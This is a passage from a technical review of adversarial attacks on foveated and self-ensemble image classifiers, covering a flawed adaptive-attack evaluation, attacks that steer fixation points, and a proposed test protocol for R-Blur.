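| Dataset | System | No attack | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy listed for the last attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-resolution input only | 89.2 | 41.4 | 21.9 |
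| CIFAR-10 | Three self-ensembles | 90.2 | 71.9 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Multi-resolution input only | 65.7 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | One self-ensemble | 65.7 | 46.3 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Three self-ensembles | 67.7 | 48.2 | 37.3 |

At the time, the best adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. With light adversarial training, the three self-ensembles reached 78.1% and 51.3%. These would have been new records, although the CIFAR-10 result comes from only 128 images and has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points.

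The gap between the last two columns probably arises because the reported accuracy comes from running the attacked images through the model once more, with new random noise and shifts. If so, up to about 20 points of that accuracy come from images that fooled the model during the attack but not on the later run. Counting these images as robust is defensible for a random model, which can also make chance mistakes unrelated to the perturbation. But such a large gap suggests that many perturbations were fitted to one particular draw of noise and shifts, and that averaging over more draws would have made the attack stronger.

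CrossMax may also interfere with gradients. Because it selects one value for each class, the gradient passes only through the layer that supplies that value and the layers that set the subtracted maxima. When the attack changes the image enough for another layer to supply the value, the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this to give the attacker a moving target. They tried variants of the rule and concluded that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients by accident.

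### The re-evaluation and its error

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr (2024) disagreed in *Gradient masking all-at-once*, arguing that both the randomness and the ensembling method severely mask the gradients. They reported an adaptive attack that brought robust accuracy close to zero.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that this attack exceeded its own perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. The code kept each pixel within 8/255 of its value at the start of a round, but each new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The perturbation measured 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and about 30.5/255 after four, and could in principle reach 160/255. In one example it reached 83/255, which is clearly visible. The attack's first author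 confirmed the mistake to Fort in December 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later.

The near-zero accuracy therefore does not show how the defence performs at 8/255. The argument about masked gradients does not depend on the faulty code, so it still counts against the defence. Fort ran his own adaptive attacks with the correct limit and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. His figure does not directly correct the one from Zhang and colleagues, because he tested a self-ensemble of all 54 layers with readouts, a much stronger model than the demonstration version they had attacked.

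If the exact accuracy was not far above 20%, the adaptive attack cut the originally reported 46 to 48% by more than half and left the model well below the adversarially trained record of 42.7%. The note doesn't report the number of images or the attack settings, and the attack came from one of the defence's inventors. Like any accuracy measured under attack, the figure is an upper limit on robustness. Fort accepts that the defence is somewhat vulnerable to properly bounded attacks and claims only that its robustness is "non-trivial".

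Fort also questions whether all of these attacks should count as successes. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same wrong answers as the model. Some perturbations at 8/255 may change what a tiny, ambiguous picture appears to show. But two examples are too few to show how often this happens, and he does not report how the audience classified the unaltered pictures. If he is right, the same test also understates the robustness of adversarially trained models, so the defence would not necessarily compare better with them.

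### How much of this applies to foveation

The ensemble has no fovea. Every version of the image has the same resolution from edge to edge, so the random shifts of at most 3 pixels don't change which part is sharp. CrossMax and the readouts from intermediate layers account for much of the reported accuracy, and they have no counterpart in the retina. Multi-resolution input alone is closer to the cortical model's four scales, and its accuracy was 41% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on CIFAR-100 before anyone tried an adaptive attack. Even this input includes strong random noise, which was the most effective single component of R-Blur.

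The result is thus poor evidence of how robust foveated networks are, but it is more useful for working out how to test them, because several foveated models share the disputed features: random views, noise and a selective way of combining scores. The ensemble had record accuracy under a standard set of attacks, but a more careful attack by its co-inventor substantially lowered that estimate.

More generally, random fixation protects a model only to the extent that the harmful pixel changes differ between fixation points. Using random fixation points during training trains a network to give the same output at all of them. If it learned this perfectly, so that the score depended on the original image in exactly the same way at every fixation point, all the gradients would be equal. Averaging them would then cancel nothing, and an attack on one view would work on every other. Training for consistent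 outputs therefore works against the benefit of random views. This does not prove that the protection must vanish, because a network might give consistent outputs on natural images but still respond differently to perturbations at different fixation points.

In *On the Limits of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) made this argument for random preprocessing in general, and added that many such defences have too little randomness to stop even well-configured PGD. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) studied defences that combine many random transformations. They found that an earlier evaluation had used a BPDA attack too weak to be informative, and that a better attack defeated even a version of the defence they had tuned for robustness.

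A defender can also use EOT. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) describes a network that averages its scores over several crops, nine for handwritten digits. During training, the attack maximises the loss summed over all the crops, and the network learns from the resulting images. In a foveated model, views from different fixation points would replace the crops, so the network would train on perturbations that still work when the fixation point changes.

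## Attacks on the choice of fixation

Expectation over transformation suits models that sample fixation points independently of the image. Many foveated models use the image to choose fixation points, so the same pixel changes can alter both the classifier's input at a given fixation point and the choice of fixation point. Most of the attacks described so far aimed only to alter the classifier's input.

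### One perturbation, two effects

Suppose a policy π picks the fixation point l from the image that the system receives. The attacker's full problem is then

maximise L( f(A_l(x + δ)), y ), with l = π(x + δ) and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The perturbation δ affects both the image that the classifier f receives and the choice of fixation point l. For a model that takes several glimpses, l stands for the whole sequence of fixation points. A common shortcut is to compute π(x) on the clean image and keep that point throughout the attack. This frozen attack can make a model look either more or less robust than it is.

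An invented example shows both errors. A model fixates on point Q if the policy scores it higher than point P, and on P otherwise. The attacker may change each of three pixels by up to 1 unit in either direction. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class, so the model classifies the image correctly as long as the margin is positive.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
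|---|---|---|
| Margin when looking at P | 3 − δ₁ − δ₂ | 1.6 − δ₁ − δ₂ |
| Margin when looking at Q | 1 − δ₂ − δ₃ | 2.5 − δ₂ − δ₃ |
| Policy's preference for P over Q | 0.5 − δ₃ | 0.5 − δ₁ |

On image 1, a frozen attack can lower the margin at P only to 1, so the image counts as robust in the test. But an attacker who sets δ₂ and δ₃ to 1 makes the model fixate on Q, where the margin is −1. Testing with the frozen attack overestimates robustness because it leaves out the view from Q.

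On image 2, the frozen attack sets δ₁ and δ₂ to 1 and lowers the margin at P to −0.4. In the real system, this perturbation also moves the fixation point to Q, where the margin is 1.5 and the answer stays correct. The frozen attack therefore underestimates robustness on this image, because no perturbation succeeds against the real system. Keeping the fixation point at P requires a δ₁ of 0.5 or below, which leaves a margin of at least 0.1, and the margin at Q never drops below 0.5.

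Frozen accuracy and true robust accuracy are both 50% on these two images, but the two evaluations give opposite results for each image. Similar averages therefore do not prove that freezing the fixation point was harmless. If both attacks are as strong as possible, their results can differ only on images where the attacker can move the fixation point, so the share of such images is an upper limit on the error in frozen accuracy.

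A policy that picks the highest point of a heat map provides no gradient for moving the fixation point. An attacker can get around this by choosing a destination t in advance and maximising

L( f(A_t(x + δ)), y ) + c · log h_t(x + δ)

where h_t is the probability that the heat map gives to t, and c sets how much the attack values steering over misclassification. Both terms have ordinary gradients. The attacker repeats this for several destinations and checks each result on the unmodified model.

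### R-Blur's frozen fixations

R-Blur gets its fixation points from DeepGaze-III, a network trained to predict where people look. According to *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, the sequence starts at the top left corner of the image. R-Blur blurs the image with that corner as the fixation point, and DeepGaze-III turns the result into a heat map. The system draws the next fixation point from the map, masks the area around it to keep the points from clustering, and repeats this until it has five points. A perturbation that moves an early fixation point can therefore change all the later ones.

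Shah and colleagues used the R-Blur classifier itself as the feature extractor for DeepGaze-III, so a perturbation that distorts the classifier's features could also disturb the gaze prediction, even without being designed to. Their attack could not show this because they computed the five fixation points on the unattacked image and did not update them during or after APGD. They did this to remove randomness, which is sensible when the points are drawn at random. But a system in use receives only the attacked image, so it has to compute its fixation points from that image.

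Freezing the fixation points probably does not invalidate the main conclusion on Ecoset-10, because preset points did as well under attack as predicted ones, and an attacker cannot move preset points. The version with gaze prediction might still lose accuracy if it had to recompute its points.

Two features of the procedure would make it harder for an attacker to steer the fixations. With fixation at the top left corner, most of the image is blurred, so fine perturbations in the blurred area have little effect on the first heat map. The masking also prevents the attacker from sending all five glimpses to the same useless patch.

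### The best of 49 fixation points

Shah and colleagues also tested how much R-Blur could gain from better fixation points. They placed 49 points on an even grid and ran the model once from each. To test it under attack, they ran a separate APGD attack for each point, with fixation held at that point and an L∞ budget of 0.004. They counted an image as correct if the model gave the right label from at least one point.

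Under this rule, accuracy on clean images rose by 5 percentage points on Ecoset-10, 11 on Ecoset and 10 on ImageNet. Accuracy under attack improved less. On some images only a few fixation points worked, and these were not always at the centre or in the corners.

Like FALcon's lenient scoring rule, this one needs the correct label, so it is not a defence. It gives an upper limit for any method that chooses one of the 49 points before the attack. Part of the gain comes from having 49 attempts at each image, whereas the plain ResNet that Shah and colleagues use for comparison had only one. A model that guessed at random, independently at each point, would be right at least once on 99.4% of images with ten classes and on 4.8% with 1,000 classes. Predictions from neighbouring points are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller.

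Attack failures accumulate in the same way. Suppose an image is vulnerable from every point, but APGD fails to find an adversarial perturbation 2% of the time, independently at each point. The test would then have a 63% chance of counting the image as robust.

The limit does not strictly apply to a policy that reacts to the attacked image. Each perturbation in the test only had to work from one fixation point, so a policy that chose a different point might avoid its effect. In practice, the attacker would account for this by solving the joint problem.

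The opposite count, in which an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly from all 49 points, would be more informative about security. On clean images, it would show how much an attacker could gain by controlling the fixation point of a single glimpse. Shah and colleagues do not report this figure. They do report that averaging over more fixation points, which requires neither the label nor a choice of the best point, raises ImageNet accuracy both with and without an attack.

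### Attacks on saliency and gaze predictors

Luo and colleagues called their saliency maps robust, but they tested them only against perturbations aimed at the classifiers' labels. Their saliency model, SALICON, used the same kinds of network as the classifiers, so its stability suggests that such perturbations shift gaze only slightly, but it provides no evidence about perturbations designed to shift gaze.

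*Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (2019) covers deliberate attacks on saliency predictors. *Deep Saliency Prior for Reducing Visual Distraction* (2021) shows an example in which optimised noise lowers a model's predicted saliency in the regions that had scored highest. Saliency predictors are neural networks with ordinary gradients, so there is no obvious reason they would resist methods that work on classifiers.

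*Follow My Eyes* (2026) reports success rates for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker corrupts some of the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a chosen trigger appears in its input. The targeted models predict the sequence of fixations a person makes when searching a scene for a named object. One attack redirected the predicted search towards an object of the attacker's choice in up to 61% of inputs with the trigger. Another added fixations to the predicted search, which still found the right object. It succeeded in up to 93.5% of cases with as few as 540 corrupted examples, or 2.5% of the training data.

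These percentages are weak evidence about perturbations of 4/255, because a backdoor requires access to the training data and its trigger need not be small. They matter for a defence that relies on a gaze predictor from an outside supplier. A frozen protocol would not detect such a backdoor if the trigger appeared only in the attacked image.

An attacker could also add fixations to waste computation rather than to cause misclassification. The Foveated Dynamic Transformer of Akkaya and colleagues needs an average of 3.01 billion multiply-accumulate operations per image when its target is 50% of the tokens. A perturbation that made it select every token would raise this by roughly half, to about 4.6 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues switched off GFNet's early stopping in their tests, so they could not have detected an attack that made GFNet use more fixations.

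There is only indirect evidence on whether an attack can steer where a glimpse model looks. One perturbation drew S3TA's attention from a bird to some branches, but S3TA assigns a weight to every location, which makes steering easier to optimise than in a model that picks a single location.

A gradient-free attack such as SPSA can also find perturbations that move the fixation point, because it measures the output of the whole model. Its success depends on how close the policy is to choosing a different location. Suppose the policy's top-scoring location leads the second by g, and SPSA's random patterns shift that lead with a standard deviation of s. If g equals s, about 16% of the patterns move the fixation point, and the attack can measure the effect. If g is four times s, only about 0.003% do, and a batch of 8,192 patterns would usually contain none. Kiritani and Ono used batches of that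 size, but their model avoids this problem because its preferred position changes gradually with the image.

### What each evaluation covered

The table compares the attacks on the main defences. Unless stated otherwise, budgets are L∞ limits and accuracies are for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. "EOT samples" is the number of random draws averaged at each attack step.

| Defence | Gradients through the transform | Fixation points | Recomputed under attack | EOT samples | Steps | Largest budget in the main test | Robust accuracy |
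|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object crop | No, computed on the crop itself | Fixed, from an annotated box | No | None | BFGS search | 5.3/255 on average | 10–19% (top five) |
| Retinal warp | Yes | Fixed, five points | Not applicable | Not needed | 1,000 | 5.1/255 | 0.2% (10 classes) |
| Four-scale cortical model | Yes | Fixed, five points | Not applicable | Not needed | 1,000 | 5.1/255 | 0.8% (10 classes) |
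| Recurrent log-polar model | Yes, but not through the choice of location | From the image, plus noise | Yes | 1 | 300 | 2/255 | 29% (6% on small images) |
| R-Blur | Yes | From the clean image | No | 1 (10 in a check) | 25 | 2/255 | 2% |
| GFNet | No, transfer only | From the image | Yes | None | 10 | 8/255 | 32% |
| FALcon | No, transfer only | Fixed grid, then a box chosen from the image | Yes | None | 10 | 8/255 | At most 12% |
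| Saccader | Yes, but not through the choice of location | From the image | Yes | Not needed | 300 | 2/255 | 0.2% |
| S3TA with adversarial training | Yes, including attention | Soft weights from the image | Yes | Not needed | 200 | 16/255 | 9.8% |
| Foveated Dynamic Transformer, 50% target | Yes, but not through the selection | Tokens chosen from the image | Yes | 1 (2 in one attack) | 5 | 25.5/255 | 2.5% (100 classes) |
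| SAFER-AiD with ResNet-50 | Yes, but not through the policy | Random at first, then from the image | Not reported | Not reported | 25 | 4/255 | 40% |

The accuracies cannot be used to rank the defences, because the attack budgets and numbers of classes differ. The figures for GFNet and FALcon are each the lowest accuracy across several transfer attacks, and FALcon's may have been calculated with its lenient scoring rule.

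Among the foveated designs, the attacks on the retinal warp and the cortical model were the most complete, because the fixation points were preset and the gradients covered everything else. The gradient attacks on models that select locations or tokens from the image did not include the effect of changing that selection. This omission matters most for SAFER-AiD, which has the highest accuracy in the table and the least complete description of the attack, and hardly matters for Saccader, whose accuracy was already close to zero.

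It is also unclear how much an attacker would gain by steering SAFER-AiD. In the transfer tests by Liu and colleagues, random squares did nearly as well as learned ones, so an attack that only made the choice of squares random would do little damage. An attacker could instead look for the worst squares. With three glimpses there are only 560 possible sets of squares, few enough to try every one on a sample of images.

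### A test of the complete system

R-Blur would be a good subject for a joint attack, because its code accompanies the paper and its frozen results provide a baseline. The test could use 2,000 ImageNet photographs and the 1,000 test images of Ecoset-10, with L∞ budgets of 0.002, 0.004, 0.008 and 4/255. It should compare three versions of the same trained classifier, with preset, random and predicted fixation points. The third version must predict its fixation points from whatever image it receives.

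For the first round, the evaluator would fix the noise pattern and take the highest point of each heat map instead of drawing from it. The version with predicted points would then face these attacks:

1. **Frozen attack.** Run APGD for 100 steps from five random starts, with the fixation points from the clean image. Score the results once with those points and once with recomputed points. The difference measures the effect of accidental gaze shifts.
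2. **Following attack.** Recompute the points after every step, but leave their movement out of the gradient.
3. **Steering attack.** Change the image only to move the fixation points, aiming for the five grid points where the classifier has the highest loss on the clean image. Then classify the clean image from the points reached, so that any loss of accuracy comes from gaze alone.
4. **Joint attack.** Maximise the classification loss plus c times the sum of log h_t over the five destinations, with c set to 0.1, 1 and 10. Use the five worst grid points, the next five worst and five random ones as destinations, and start from the results of the frozen and steering attacks as well as from random noise.
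5. **Gradient-free attack.** Run SPSA on the complete system for 300 of the images, with 8,192 patterns per step and 100 steps, to look for perturbations that the other attacks missed.

Every score should come from the complete system with recomputed fixation points, except the diagnostic scores in the frozen and steering attacks. An image counts as robust only if the system classifies it correctly after every attack. The preset version needs only the frozen and gradient-free attacks.

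In the second round, the evaluator would restore the random draws and fresh noise and include the version with random points. The attack would average gradients over 1 draw per step, then 4, 16 and 64, until accuracy stopped falling. The final score would be the average accuracy over 20 new runs per attacked image.

The computing time is manageable. R-Blur with gaze prediction classifies 29 images a second, and an attack step takes about three times as long as a classification. Running the frozen attack on 2,000 images, with five starts of 100 steps each, would therefore take roughly 29 hours per perturbation budget on similar hardware if the system recomputed its gaze at every step. It would take less time with frozen points.

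R-Blur's frozen accuracy on ImageNet is 18% at a budget of 0.004, so testing 2,000 images gives a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The evaluator should also compare the results image by image, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. If accuracy were clearly lower with predicted points than with preset points, choosing fixations from the image would be a weakness. Clearly higher accuracy with predicted points under the joint attack would be direct evidence that moving the fovea to suit the image makes this classifier more robust.
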